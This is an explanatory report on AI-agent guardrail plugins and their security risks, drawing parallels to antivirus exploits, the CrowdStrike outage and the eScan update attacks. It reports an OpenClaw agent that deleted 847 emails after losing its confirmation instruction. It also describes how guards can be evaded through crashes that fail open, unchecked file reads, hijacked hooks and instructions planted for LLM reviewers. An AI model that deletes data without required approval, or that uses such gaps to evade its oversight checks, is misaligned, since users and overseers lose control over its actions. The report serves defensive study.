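# Guardrail plugins for AI agents as a security risk

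## What a guardrail plugin does and what access it has

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer. It runs commands, edits files and fetches web pages, often through dozens of steps without a person watching each one. A guardrail plugin is an add-on that checks what an agent does and warns about or blocks actions that look dangerous. The plugin is itself third-party software that runs on the user's machine, sees most of what the agent does, and usually gets updates over the internet. A flaw in it or a hijacked update can therefore do damage that wouldn't have happened if the user hadn't installed the plugin.

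How that can happen depends on some mechanical details of how agents run.

### One command, from request to verdict

A language model only produces text, and the agent harness is the program that turns that text into action. *Your Agent Harness Has More Privilege Than Your Agent* (Sarig, 2026) lists the parts of a harness: the loop that keeps calling the model, the list of available tools, the code that manages what the model can currently see, the permissions layer, the hooks and the session log. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are all harnesses.

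Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model selects a folder of temporary build files for deletion. The model can't delete the folder directly, so it produces a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, in this case run a shell command that removes the folder. Before running the command, the harness looks for hooks, which are commands or checks that it runs automatically at set moments. Anthropic's documentation describes a nearly identical case.

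The harness first compares the tool's name with the filter on each hook. A hook can also have a narrower filter, so that it runs only for delete commands, for example. If the hook matches, the harness starts it and passes it a structured description of the request, including the tool's name and the full text of the command. The hook can then return a decision to allow the call, deny it, or ask the user. It can also return a changed version of the command, in which case the harness may run something other than what the model wrote. If the hook returns nothing, the call still has to pass the harness's normal permission check.

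When a hook denies a command, the harness blocks the command and gives the model the reason. The model can then try something else. If several hooks match the same call, they run in parallel and the harness applies the strictest decision, so one denial blocks the call even if every other hook approves it.

Hooks can also run when a session starts, when the user submits a prompt, after a tool has run, and when the agent finishes its turn. A hook that runs after a tool receives the result as well as the request, but it runs too late to stop the tool. A hook can be a script, a web address to which the harness posts the details, or a prompt to a second language model that returns the verdict.

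Anthropic documents gaps in this arrangement. If the user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code pastes the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call, so no hook can check the read. Anthropic also describes the narrower filter on shell commands as best-effort, and recommends the permission system for any rule that must always hold.

### Plugins, marketplaces and one guard in detail

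Most people who want a guard will install a plugin rather than write the hooks themselves. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* defines a plugin as a self-contained directory of components, which can include hooks, instructions, scripts and tool servers (programs that offer the model extra tools). Plugins come from a marketplace, a catalogue from which the harness installs and updates them. Anthropic compares adding a marketplace to adding an app store, since the user still chooses each plugin separately.

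Before installing a plugin, Claude Code shows a panel that can list the hooks and tool servers the plugin would add. For some marketplaces, Anthropic notes, the panel shows only a message that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, written for Red Hat's developer site, Kapner (2026) found no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox around a running plugin, so the user has to trust the developer.

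Anthropic's own guardrail plugin, security-guidance, is a useful example because it is popular and thoroughly documented. Its listing page, *Security Guidance*, listed 241,800 installs in early December 2026. The plugin looks for security holes in the code that Claude writes, a narrower job than that of some other guards. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes checks at three points.

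The plugin's quickest check runs on each file edit. It scans the new content for known risky patterns, such as functions that execute arbitrary text as code, and adds a warning to what the model sees next. The check doesn't use a model, and each warning appears once per pattern per file in a session. According to the documentation, the warning comes after the edit is made, which also fits the kind of hook the plugin registers. The listing page, however, describes the warning as coming before the edit.

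When the agent finishes a turn, the plugin sends a diff of everything that changed in the project during that turn, including changes made through shell commands, to a separate Claude. This reviewer has a fresh context and instructions to look only for problems. It catches problems that no text pattern would, such as a page that doesn't check whether the visitor is an administrator. It reviews up to 30 changed files, and if it finds a problem, the plugin prompts the first Claude to fix it.

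The deepest review runs when Claude commits or pushes code (records a snapshot of the project or sends it to a shared server). The reviewing model also reads the surrounding files to judge whether a suspicious line is reachable and unsafe. This review runs at most 20 times an hour, and only for commits that Claude makes through its shell tool, not for those the developer makes by hand.

Security-guidance is one of the milder guardrail plugins. Anthropic writes that "none of the layers block writes or commits", so the plugin only advises, and the model that wrote the code makes the fixes. It still has broad access. It reads every edit, takes a baseline of the project at each prompt, reads neighbouring source files, and loads extra rules from files in the user's home folder and the project. On its first run, it also creates a Python environment in the home folder and downloads Anthropic's Agent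 SDK, a library for running Claude from other programs. If that fails, the plugin provides weaker reviews or none. Installing the plugin therefore also means trusting the channel that delivers the library.

### Other guards, and why people want them

The antivirus industry has moved into this market. Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, makes *Sage*, an open-source guard that, unlike security-guidance, can block tool calls. It picks web addresses, commands, file paths and package names out of each call, checks them against local rules and online reputation services, and returns allow, ask or deny. Norton's *FAQ* describes the same engine under the name Safe AI and lists support for Claude Code, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the personal agent OpenClaw. Avast includes it in the free and paid versions of its main product. Sharing one engine spreads protection efficiently, but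 a mistake in it could affect customers of several brands at once.

Some vendors sell guardrails to companies that buy security centrally. CrowdStrike, for example, announced in *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* that its product connects to Claude Code's hooks, where it checks prompts and tool calls and can block them.

*Prismor* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a small open-source project of the same name. At first it only logs actions that violate its rules, and the user then chooses which rules should block. Its developers score their own presets. The one for feature work on unfamiliar code gets 31 percent coverage and 9 percent friction, while the one that cuts off the network and the shell gets 100 percent and 90 percent. Self-assigned scores deserve little weight as measurements, but a guard that stops everything dangerous surely also stops most of the work.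 Every vendor faces pressure to make its guard less annoying, and this affects what the guard does when it fails or can't tell whether an action is safe.

*Gen Agent Trust Hub Introduces Agent Detection and Response* (Křoustek, 2026) describes an incident that shows why someone might want a guardrail. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before doing anything to her email. When the session ran long, the agent compressed its memory to keep going, and her instruction was among the first things lost. The agent deleted 847 emails before Yue could reach the machine and stop it.

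Křoustek works for Gen Digital, which offers a guard, but the story is still a decent argument for hooks. A hook is code outside the model's context, so it can't disappear from the context the way an instruction can. If Yue's rule had been a hook that matched the deletion calls, it would have run on the last email as well as the first.

The other common worries involve an attacker. When installing software, models sometimes generate names of packages that don't exist, and attackers register likely names in advance and publish malware under them. A web page or bug report can contain hidden instructions that redirect an agent halfway through a task. Pogorelec adds the risk that an agent opens a file of passwords while debugging and sends the contents somewhere. In each case, the harmful step is one of many, and the agent takes it faster than a person can read.

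### What a hook can reach

Anthropic warns that hooks which run shell commands do so "with your full user permissions". In practice that covers a great deal:

- The hook can read, change or delete any file that the user's account can. On a developer's machine this means source code, documents and private keys, and also the harness's own session logs, which Sarig describes as a full and rarely encrypted transcript of every secret that passed through the agent's context.
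- It inherits the environment variables of the harness, the named settings that programs pass to one another. Developers routinely keep passwords and access keys there. Claude Code strips out a few variables used for telemetry, and strips more if the user turns on an option for it.
- With those keys, and with the login tokens that command-line tools leave in the home folder, it can act on outside services. To the service it looks like the user.
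- It can open network connections, as any ordinary program can. Many guards have to: Sage looks up web addresses, and security-guidance sends code to a model for review.
- It can steer the agent. A hook that runs before a tool call can rewrite the call, and text that a hook returns can go into what the model reads next. Sarig calls a compromised hook a "silent man-in-the-middle" for every tool the agent uses.

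The model's command to delete a folder has to pass the hooks and then the permission check, but a hook's own commands go through neither. The user agreed to them once, when installing the plugin, and according to Kapner most developers do so without reading any of the source code.

Some of a guardrail plugin's access is justified. To block an action, the plugin must run before the action happens and see it in full. Křoustek argues that it should also run on the user's machine, inside the agent's loop, because only a local component sees the sequence of earlier actions. That sequence can show whether a file deletion is routine or the agent is covering its tracks. Local analysis also avoids sending source code and prompts to a vendor's servers for inspection.

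A guardrail plugin has to run where it can inspect the agent's actions, but it doesn't need the ability to delete the user's home folder. According to Gen Digital, its Sage plugin needs the text of the tool call, a set of rules and a few online lookups. Sage gets more access than that because the easiest way for the harness to start a hook is as an ordinary process belonging to the user. Hooks that run with the user's full permissions violate the principle of least privilege, under which a component gets only the access its task requires.

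### Versions, copies and failures

A few more terms come up whenever a guard goes wrong, most of them about how software gets from its author to the user.

Plugin developers usually keep their code in a repository, which stores a history of snapshots. A commit hash is a fingerprint computed from one snapshot, so changing a single character in the snapshot produces a different hash. A tag is a label on a snapshot, such as "v2.1". People prefer tags because they are easier to read, but whoever controls the repository can move a tag to a different snapshot unless the tag is protected.

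A pin records the only version of a plugin that may be installed on a machine. Pinning to a hash fixes the contents, but pinning to a tag or version number fixes only a name, so somebody has to make sure the name still refers to the same code. In Claude Code, a plugin's author can set a version in the plugin's description file, which Anthropic says generally keeps users on that version until the author changes it.

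An update channel delivers new code, rules or data to installed software. For Claude Code plugins, the main channel is the marketplace. Automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off by default for third-party ones, so users of security-guidance normally get new versions without doing anything.

A cache is a locally stored copy. It becomes stale if it stays in use after the original changes or its author withdraws it. Claude Code updates its copies of plugins on disk after a session starts, but the running session keeps whatever it had already loaded.

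A guard can break, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to the action it was checking. The guard can fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which stops it. Claude Code mostly fails open. If a hook crashes, times out or has a typo in its file path, the tool call usually goes ahead to the normal permission check. Since version 2.1.295, hook developers can choose to block the call instead. Gen Digital advertises failing open as a feature of Sage, on the grounds that security should never break the user's workflow. Customers can reasonably want this, but it also lets an attacker switch off the guard by making it crash. If a guard fails closed, a fault in it can halt all work on every machine that has it.

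### Three ways a guard does harm

The public cases, from antivirus engines to agent plugins, sort into three kinds.

Hostile input can exploit a flaw in the guard itself. A guard examines suspicious material, so an attacker can choose some of what it reads, such as a file, a web page, a package or the text of a command. If the code that examines this material has a bug, the material can trigger it, and whatever follows happens with the guard's permissions. Every guard therefore adds to the attack surface of the machine it protects, which is the set of all points where an attacker's input can reach a program. When the reviewer is a language model, an attack may not need a bug in the usual sense, because the file under review can contain instructions addressed to the reviewer.

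An attacker who takes over the author's account, the repository, or a library that the plugin downloads can replace the guard's code or rules and send out the new version by the same route as genuine updates. This is a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through software they already trust, so caution about unfamiliar downloads doesn't protect them. Replacing only the rules can be enough, since a guard whose rules permit everything still starts and appears to work normally. A vendor can also push out a faulty update by mistake, which can cause an outage because the plugin has wide access and updates are delivered automatically.

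A guardrail plugin can be outdated or not running at all. If it has stopped without the user noticing, the machine is about as exposed as it would be with no plugin, but the user may let the agent work unattended for an hour because they think the plugin is checking it. An outdated plugin can be worse than a stopped one, because it still has full access, along with any vulnerabilities that newer versions have fixed.

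Fast automatic updates fix known flaws sooner, but they leave less time for anyone to notice a malicious release before it is installed everywhere. Strictly pinning the plugin's version blocks new malicious releases, but it also blocks fixes for known flaws.

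## Symantec, Kaspersky and others: antivirus engines attacked through the files they scanned

Antivirus programs watched computers for hostile activity long before guardrail plugins existed, and attackers have exploited flaws in security software for more than twenty years. The weak point is often the engine, the component that opens each file, works out what it contains and looks for malware. An attacker may only need to email someone a file to get the engine to read it, which is easier than persuading that person to run an unfamiliar program.

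### Why engines make good targets

Before an engine can search a file, it has to parse the file, splitting it into parts according to the rules of its format. An email attachment might be a ZIP archive containing a Word document with a picture in it, and the engine has to parse each layer. *Breaking Antivirus Software* (Koret, 2014), a talk at the 44CON security conference, lists 22 examples of formats an engine must handle, from PDFs and icons to programs for three operating systems.

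An antivirus engine has a harder job than most programs because it has to make sense of malformed files, which may be malicious. Adobe's PDF reader, as Koret points out, can refuse a malformed PDF. The number of parsers in an engine also tends to grow. Customers want the engine to cover a new format as soon as an exploit for it appears, and Koret complains that vendors keep code for viruses and packing tools from the days of MS-DOS.

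According to Koret, vendors write almost all antivirus engines in C or C++ because those languages are fast. But in both languages, the programmer has to check that data will fit in the memory set aside for it. If a parser relies on a false length stated in a file, it can write past the end of that memory and overwrite whatever is next to it, which is called a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes, but a carefully designed file can make it run the attacker's instructions.

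Those instructions run with the engine's privileges. In every engine Koret tested, a successful attacker gained control of root or SYSTEM, the most powerful accounts on Linux and Windows. The major web browsers also parse hostile files, but they do much of that work in a sandbox, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the parser needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the machine. Koret found that an attacker generally needed only one flaw to do this through an antivirus engine.

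### One Symantec engine in many products

Tavis Ormandy worked at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. In 2016 he published several critical vulnerabilities in the antivirus products of Symantec, which then also owned the Norton brand, and wrote that they were "as bad as it gets."

The flaws affected all of Symantec's antivirus products because they shared the same core engine. These products included Norton Security and Norton 360 for home users, Symantec Endpoint Protection for businesses, and the scanners that companies ran on their email and document servers. Such flaws are especially dangerous in email scanners, which have to read messages from strangers.

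One flaw was in the code that unpacks compressed programs. Developers sometimes compress a program with a tool called a packer. The result looks nothing like the original, so an antivirus engine has to unpack it to check it for malware. Engines include dedicated unpackers for the common packers. For the rest, they use an emulator, which imitates a computer closely enough to let the program unpack itself. Ormandy considers both unpackers and emulators extremely hard to write safely.

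Symantec's unpacker for one commercial packer could copy more data into memory than it had made room for. Ormandy questioned Symantec's decision to run its unpackers on Windows inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can corrupt the system itself.

Symantec's software intercepted every read and write on the system, so the engine inspected an attachment as soon as the mail program saved it to disk. The attack worked even if the victim never opened the email. Ormandy called the flaw wormable for this reason, meaning that a program could use it to spread between machines without human help.

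A second flaw was in the code that reads PowerPoint files. Ormandy built an exploit that worked every time against the default settings and gave full control of the machine on every platform.

He also found that Symantec had built part of the engine from open-source libraries and hadn't updated them in at least seven years, so even customers who installed every Symantec update still had the old libraries. Dozens of publicly known vulnerabilities in those libraries affected Symantec's products, and anyone could download working exploits for some of them.

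Symantec confirmed that it had fallen behind, published advisories and fixed the flaws quickly, and Ormandy thanked its security team for that. But some products couldn't update themselves, so administrators had to install the fixes by hand.

### Kaspersky, and a survey of the rest

Symantec wasn't unusually careless. The year before, Ormandy had reviewed the design of Kaspersky's antivirus software by hand and tested it by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of damaged files and recording which ones make it crash. He sent Kaspersky dozens of reports and wrote that any of the flaws could let an attacker completely compromise a user's machine. Besides file scanning, the flaws affected network intrusion detection, the inspection of encrypted web traffic and the integration with the user's browser.

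Ormandy described one case in detail, a buffer overflow in the parser for a type of application wrapper. Kaspersky had built the software without a standard compiler protection against such overflows, which Microsoft's compiler had enabled by default for years. Other companies that licensed the engine, such as the maker of ZoneAlarm, inherited the flaw. By the time Ormandy published, anyone with virus definitions from after 7 September 2015 had the fix, and he praised Kaspersky's "record breaking response times".

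Ormandy also argued that people were buying and selling antivirus exploits, and pointed to a price list that WikiLeaks had uncovered. The list suggests that researchers weren't the only people interested in these flaws, though it doesn't show how often buyers used the exploits.

Koret's survey, which he began in mid-2013, covers more vendors. He found vulnerabilities in 16 antivirus engines or products. He thinks he tested about 19 but says he doesn't remember, so 16 out of 19 isn't a reliable rate. Some products also share an engine. Bitdefender's, for example, was inside products from F-Secure, G Data, eScan and Qihoo 360, so one bug could add several products to his count.

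Koret fuzzed seven antivirus engines with a home-made system of at most ten machines and found at least one bug in each. ClamAV, an open-source engine, had a single flaw, which could make it loop almost forever. Bitdefender's engine had what he called an "amazing number" of bugs, many of them probably exploitable. Koret stressed that his equipment was modest compared with Google's, and an attacker could easily have afforded the same.

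Some of the products also made other software less safe. Operating systems load program code at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where that code is. Panda, BKAV, Kingsoft and Comodo each inserted a library without this protection into programs across the system. An attacker exploiting a bug in an unrelated program could then rely on the library's fixed position.

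Koret also reported that most engines fetched updates over unencrypted connections and that vendors commonly didn't sign them. The Russian product Dr.Web checked its downloads only with a simple checksum, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate replacement, so someone on the same local network could have supplied a false update. Dr.Web later changed the procedure.

Koret is openly hostile to the industry in his talk, and he declined to report most of his findings to vendors for free, so his conclusions about the companies' attitudes are somewhat less reliable. Several vendors confirmed and fixed the bugs, so his hostility is no reason to doubt them.

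### The Witty worm

Ormandy warned Kaspersky's competitors not to wait for a network worm that targeted their products. Such a worm had already hit the products of another security vendor, Internet Security Systems (ISS). On the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, the Witty worm began to spread through computers running ISS firewalls and intrusion detectors, which were sold under names such as BlackICE and RealSecure.

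These products inspected network traffic instead of files, but had the same kind of flaw. Their inspection module had buffer overflows in the code that parsed messages from ICQ, a chat service. The security company eEye discovered the problem on 8 March. Ten days later, eEye and ISS announced it along with fixed versions, and the worm started spreading the next day.

Shannon and Moore (2004), of the internet traffic research group CAIDA, measured the outbreak in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*. They used a "network telescope", a large block of internet addresses with almost no real computers behind them. Infected machines sent copies of the worm to random addresses, so roughly one copy in 256 landed in the block, where no other traffic should have been arriving.

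The worm infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds. So few computers were vulnerable that random spreading couldn't plausibly have reached that many so fast. Shannon and Moore concluded that whoever released it had either prepared a list of targets or broken into a set of machines beforehand. After about 45 minutes the worm had infected most of the vulnerable machines. On each one it alternated between sending copies of itself and overwriting a random piece of the hard disk, until the machine crashed or someone restarted it. Within twelve hours half of the infected machines were inactive, and the researchers thought this was mostly because the worm had damaged them.

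Shannon and Moore put the total at 12,000 machines at most. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of antivirus company F-Secure, thought this was too low, because some machines would have crashed before the telescope could notice them and others were behind additional firewalls. Either way, the outbreak was small compared with that of SQL Slammer, an earlier worm that had infected between 75,000 and 100,000 computers.

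A product with few users can still attract a worm. Witty had few possible victims, and it reached nearly all of them in under an hour. Anthropic's security-guidance plugin has about twenty times as many installs as Witty had victims. The comparison is limited, because the ISS products accepted traffic straight from the internet, while a hook normally receives its input from the harness.

Every victim of the Witty worm was running security software, and the worm could get in only through that software. The fix had been public for a day when the worm appeared on a Friday evening, so in this case it's hard to disagree with Shannon and Moore's conclusion that a security model which depends on users installing patches in time "is not viable".

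### Has it got better?

Antivirus products usually protect their own processes from interference so that malware can't switch them off. *Bare Knuckled Antivirus Breaking* (2018), by the security firm Silent Signal, reported that this self-protection could hide exploitable flaws. The firm bypassed the protection in every product it tested, and in six products from three vendors it found flaws that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. In January 2025, Silent Signal added that researchers at the firm Neodyme had since found more flaws of this type, and that several vendors had failed to deal with the underlying problem in seven years.

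Parsing bugs still occur, too. A May advisory from Microsoft (2026) describes a buffer overflow in the scanning engine of Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. A malicious file could trigger it when scanned in quarantine, where Defender keeps suspicious items. A July advisory, also from Microsoft (2026), covers another memory-handling flaw in the same engine. Microsoft rated both flaws critical and knew of no attacks that used them. Unlike Symantec's 2016 flaws, both required the user to do something first, and Defender's engine updates itself by default.

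Attackers did exploit two other Defender flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026), one let an attacker with limited access to a machine gain full SYSTEM privileges, because the engine didn't properly check where a file link led before opening the file. Attackers could use the other to stop Defender from working. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 3 June to install the fixes or stop using the product.

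Much of the trouble in 2026 came from Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft employee who publishes as Nightmare Eclipse and began releasing exploits for unpatched Windows flaws in April. The first three for Defender were BlueHammer and RedSun, which raise an attacker's privileges, and UnDefend, which interferes with updates to Defender's malware definitions. Within weeks, the security company Huntress found an intruder trying all three on a customer's network.

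Arghire (2026), in *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*, describes three more exploits, RoguePlanet, ShieldBreak and ShieldCrash, published between June and September. Each of the later two reportedly bypassed the fix for the one before it. ShieldCrash gave attackers full control of machines that had the September patches.

SignDrop, which appeared in November, exploits a bug in a Windows logging component but needs Defender's privileges to do so, as TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) explains. Microsoft had no patch in mid-November, but the attack's reach appeared limited. An outside analyst could reproduce it only on machines that had that year's Windows 11 update and had been in use for more than 90 days, and Microsoft reported that Defender detected and blocked it.

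Other vendors had problems too, though the public evidence is thinner. Headlines collected by the news aggregator ThreatCluster mention exploits for Kaspersky and CrowdStrike products in late August and early September. Gridinsoft's *Microsoft Defender CVE-2026-41091 and CVE-2026-45498 Exploited* (2026) reports Trend Micro's warning that an attacker who took over the management server for its Apex One product could use that server to reach the computers it managed.

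The pattern persists, but the attacks look different from the ones Ormandy feared. The known attacks of 2026 mostly came from intruders who already had some access and used Defender's privileges to gain more, or tried to switch it off. No public account describes anything like Witty. The list of Defender exploits is long partly because one man has a grudge against Microsoft, so it can't show that Defender is worse than its rivals or than it was five years ago.

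### Are users worse off with antivirus software?

Most people are probably still better off with antivirus software. It blocks large amounts of ordinary malware that criminals send to everyone at once, and none of these researchers disputes that. Despite his harsh criticism, Koret states that his research "is not meant to instruct users to not install AV products". Ormandy set aside the question of effectiveness and argued more narrowly that protecting yourself against opportunistic malware shouldn't make you easier to attack individually.

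None of these studies counts the infections an engine stopped, so they can't show whether those outnumber the infections that came in through it. Removing the engine would remove its bugs, but the user's mail program, browser and document reader would still have theirs, and nothing would check files before they reached those programs.

In an intrusion that Huntress investigated, Defender blocked and quarantined a copy of BlueHammer, an exploit written specifically to attack Defender, on 10 April. None of the three exploits appears to have succeeded. By Huntress's account, the intruder was rather clumsy and didn't seem to understand UnDefend, so the case doesn't prove that Defender would have stopped a more skilled attacker.

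For a home user whose main danger is mass-produced malware, an antivirus engine with a few undiscovered bugs is still worth running. A company that expects skilled attackers to target it has more reason to worry that a malicious attachment could exploit its mail scanner. Koret advised such organisations to audit the engine and isolate the machines that scan incoming traffic.

### How far the comparison with agent guards goes

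Like an antivirus engine, a guardrail plugin has to parse input that attackers write, and as with Symantec's engine and email, nobody has to open anything first. To extract file paths from a shell command reliably, as Sage tries to, the plugin has to interpret the command exactly as the shell will. Shell syntax is old and full of special cases, like many of the file formats that antivirus engines mishandled.

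Many hooks, though, are scripts in languages such as Python, which check memory bounds automatically, so a malformed input is far more likely to crash the guard than to take it over. A crash is still a problem if the harness then lets the action proceed, as Claude Code mostly does. More often, the guard interprets a command differently from the shell and lets a harmful one through. A language model used as a guard can also be misled by the text it checks.

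This affects which antivirus remedies also work for guardrail plugins. An antivirus vendor can remove most memory corruption by rewriting its parsers in a safer language, and can limit the damage from the rest by sandboxing the engine. Neither measure helps when a guardrail plugin runs without faults but misclassifies what it checks.

An attacker can also take over a guard without corrupting memory, if the guard passes the attacker's text to something that executes it. Koret found such a flaw in eScan's product for Linux. The login page put the password a visitor typed into a system command without proper checks, so an outsider could run commands on the machine. eScan fixed the flaw, but someone writing a hook script could easily make the same mistake, because hooks routinely handle command text.

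A hook has fewer privileges than an antivirus engine. It normally runs as the user, so malware already running under that user's account would gain little by exploiting it, and most of the Defender attacks of 2026 have no close equivalent for hooks. The exception is a harness that confines the agent's commands but not its hooks. In that case, a flaw in the guard could give a hijacked agent access to files and keys that the harness had kept from it.

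## CrowdStrike and eScan: security software that failed through its own updates

Security software can also damage the machines it protects without encountering a hostile file, because its vendor regularly sends updates to all of them. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which now also sells a guard for Claude Code, crashed millions of its customers' computers. In two separate campaigns, attackers delivered malware through the updates of eScan, an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies.

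### Program updates and content updates

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack and can block what it finds. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, as Symantec's unpackers did. CrowdStrike updates it in two ways.

A program update replaces the sensor with a new version. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company tests such an update automatically and manually, tries it on its own machines, releases it to early adopters and finally releases it to everyone. Customers could choose to keep some machines one or two versions behind.

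CrowdStrike uses content updates to respond to new attack techniques without releasing a new version of its sensor program. Each update gives the program a new file of patterns to look for. In July 2024, these updates had to pass an automated validator, but CrowdStrike didn't release them in stages, and customers couldn't postpone them.

CrowdStrike's statement that content "is not code or a kernel driver" is true of the file, which holds no instructions for the processor. But the patterns in the file determine what the sensor does with the data it collects, so a new pattern can make the sensor run a code path that nobody has tested.

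### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, traces the crash to sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February. This version could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote patterns for these attacks by filling in a template, stating what each field should contain. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

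The mistake had no effect at first. The early patterns all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike released one such pattern on 5 March and three more in April, and all four worked.

On Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value and ran past the end of the list into other memory. Because this happened in the kernel, the error crashed Windows itself.

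Several rounds of checks had missed the bug. CrowdStrike's build tools didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a pattern designed to match any value. The validator examined the July patterns, but it relied on the faulty definition and treated the sensor as having 21 values.

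CrowdStrike then released the patterns without running them in a real sensor, partly because the March test and the earlier patterns had gone well. The Stack, a technology news site, criticized the company for relying on a validator instead of real deployment tests. The criticism seems fair. The sensor crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so a trial on a few ordinary computers would very probably have exposed the fault.

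CrowdStrike's faulty update file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. It disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare providers, among others. Mac and Linux machines were not affected. Staying a version or two behind did not protect Windows customers on version 7.11 or later, because that setting delayed only updates to the program, not content updates like this one.

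CrowdStrike had made or promised these changes by 6 August:

- Its build tools now check that the number of values matches the number of fields, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike planned to send the second fix to older versions by 9 August.
- Automated tests try a specific value in every field, and each new pattern goes through testing, not just the first one for a template.
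- The validator would get a further check by 19 August.
- New content goes out in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install it.
- Two outside security companies were reviewing the sensor's code.

The first two changes deal well with this bug, but staged release matters more for future bugs. Its value depends on how long CrowdStrike waits between stages, which the analysis doesn't include.

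### Updates that attackers swapped on the way

The first eScan campaign exploited a much simpler weakness. *GuptiMiner* (Milánek and Rubín, 2024), a report for Avast, found that eScan had been downloading updates over plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. Koret had criticised this practice across the industry ten years earlier.

The attackers replaced eScan's update package with their own in transit. eScan then unpacked it and loaded the code inside with eScan's privileges. The malware, which Avast named GuptiMiner, put backdoors into large corporate networks. It also installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, which is odd for such a careful operation. Milánek and Rubín traced GuptiMiner back to at least 2018 and saw possible ties to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. They didn't find out how the attackers intercepted the downloads, but assumed the attackers already had some access to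 the victim's machine or network.

Avast and eScan disagree about when this happened. According to Milánek and Rubín, eScan confirmed on 31 July 2023 that it had fixed the problem. eScan replied in an advisory that the problem dated from 2018 and 2019, when it received about 18 support tickets, all from outside India, and that it had dealt with the flaw then. It had stopped distributing updates through a partner's network and advised customers to switch to encrypted downloads "wherever possible". It also told Avast that its software had rejected unsigned programs since 2020.

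Avast was still seeing new infections in 2024. Milánek and Rubín suggest these may have come from copies of eScan that hadn't updated properly, which would make both accounts partly right. The lack of support tickets after 2019 is weak evidence that the attacks had stopped, because users who didn't notice the backdoor wouldn't have reported it.

### A malicious file on the real server

Encrypted downloads wouldn't have prevented the second attack. On 20 January 2026, someone with unauthorised access to one of eScan's regional update servers put a malicious file among the updates, and eScan's software delivered it automatically. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) reports infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia. Kaspersky could count only machines visible to its own products, so the real number may be higher.

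The malware tried to stop eScan from receiving further updates. It also changed the last update date shown in eScan, so a user who checked would have seen a recent date. When Kaspersky ran the malware on a test machine, eScan's self-protection blocked some of the tampering, but updates still failed.

Morphisec, the security company that published the first technical account, disagrees with eScan about much of what happened. SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack* reports both accounts. Morphisec said it detected the attack on 20 January and told eScan the next day. eScan says it had already found the problem through its own monitoring. It also says that the exposure lasted about two hours and that it took its update servers offline for more than eight hours. It objected to the term "supply chain attack" and consulted lawyers about Morphisec's claims.

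Morphisec and eScan also disagree about how far the attack reached. According to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026), Morphisec said the attack targeted all of its customers who used eScan, while eScan said only a small subset of eScan customers received the file. Both claims could be true, because Morphisec's customers may have been a small and unrepresentative group. eScan also found no evidence that the malware had downloaded anything further or given the attackers remote access. Kaspersky's analysis shows that the malware could download and run more code, but not how often the attackers used it to do so.

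On the name, Morphisec has the better case, since the malware arrived through software that users already trusted.

### What a signature proves

The most useful disagreement is about the malicious file's digital signature. A vendor signs an update by using a secret key to produce a short code from the file's contents. The customer's software can check this code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it. A certificate ties the public key to a company's name.

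In an early account reported by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Morphisec said the attackers had signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate. Kaspersky instead found a "fake, invalid digital signature". In *When Security Software Becomes the Threat* (2026), Dream linked the file to an eScan certificate that failed some checks, but Dream couldn't determine the certificate's exact status.

Most of the evidence points to an invalid signature, which a proper check should have rejected. eScan's software installed the update anyway, and none of these accounts explains why. If the attackers instead had eScan's secret key, a working check would have accepted their file, and eScan would have needed to cancel the certificate. eScan maintains that its product had no vulnerability, but an updater that installs a program with an invalid signature is missing an important check.

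CrowdStrike's update had no such problem. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor downloads content only from a server with the certificate it expects. The sensor then compares the file with a hash from CrowdStrike, and checks the hash again before loading the file from disk. The file that crashed 8.5 million machines was genuine and intact, so it passed these checks.

A signature can establish whose key signed an update, but not that the update is harmless. The issuer may have made a mistake, as CrowdStrike did, or lost control of the key. Milánek and Rubín found that GuptiMiner's makers had signed some of their malware with two stolen certificates.

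Where the vendor keeps its signing key also matters. Someone who takes over an update server can replace both a file and its published hash, so the two still match. A signature protects better if the signing key is on a different machine, because the intruder can replace the file but can't sign the replacement.

### Staged release, timing and rollback

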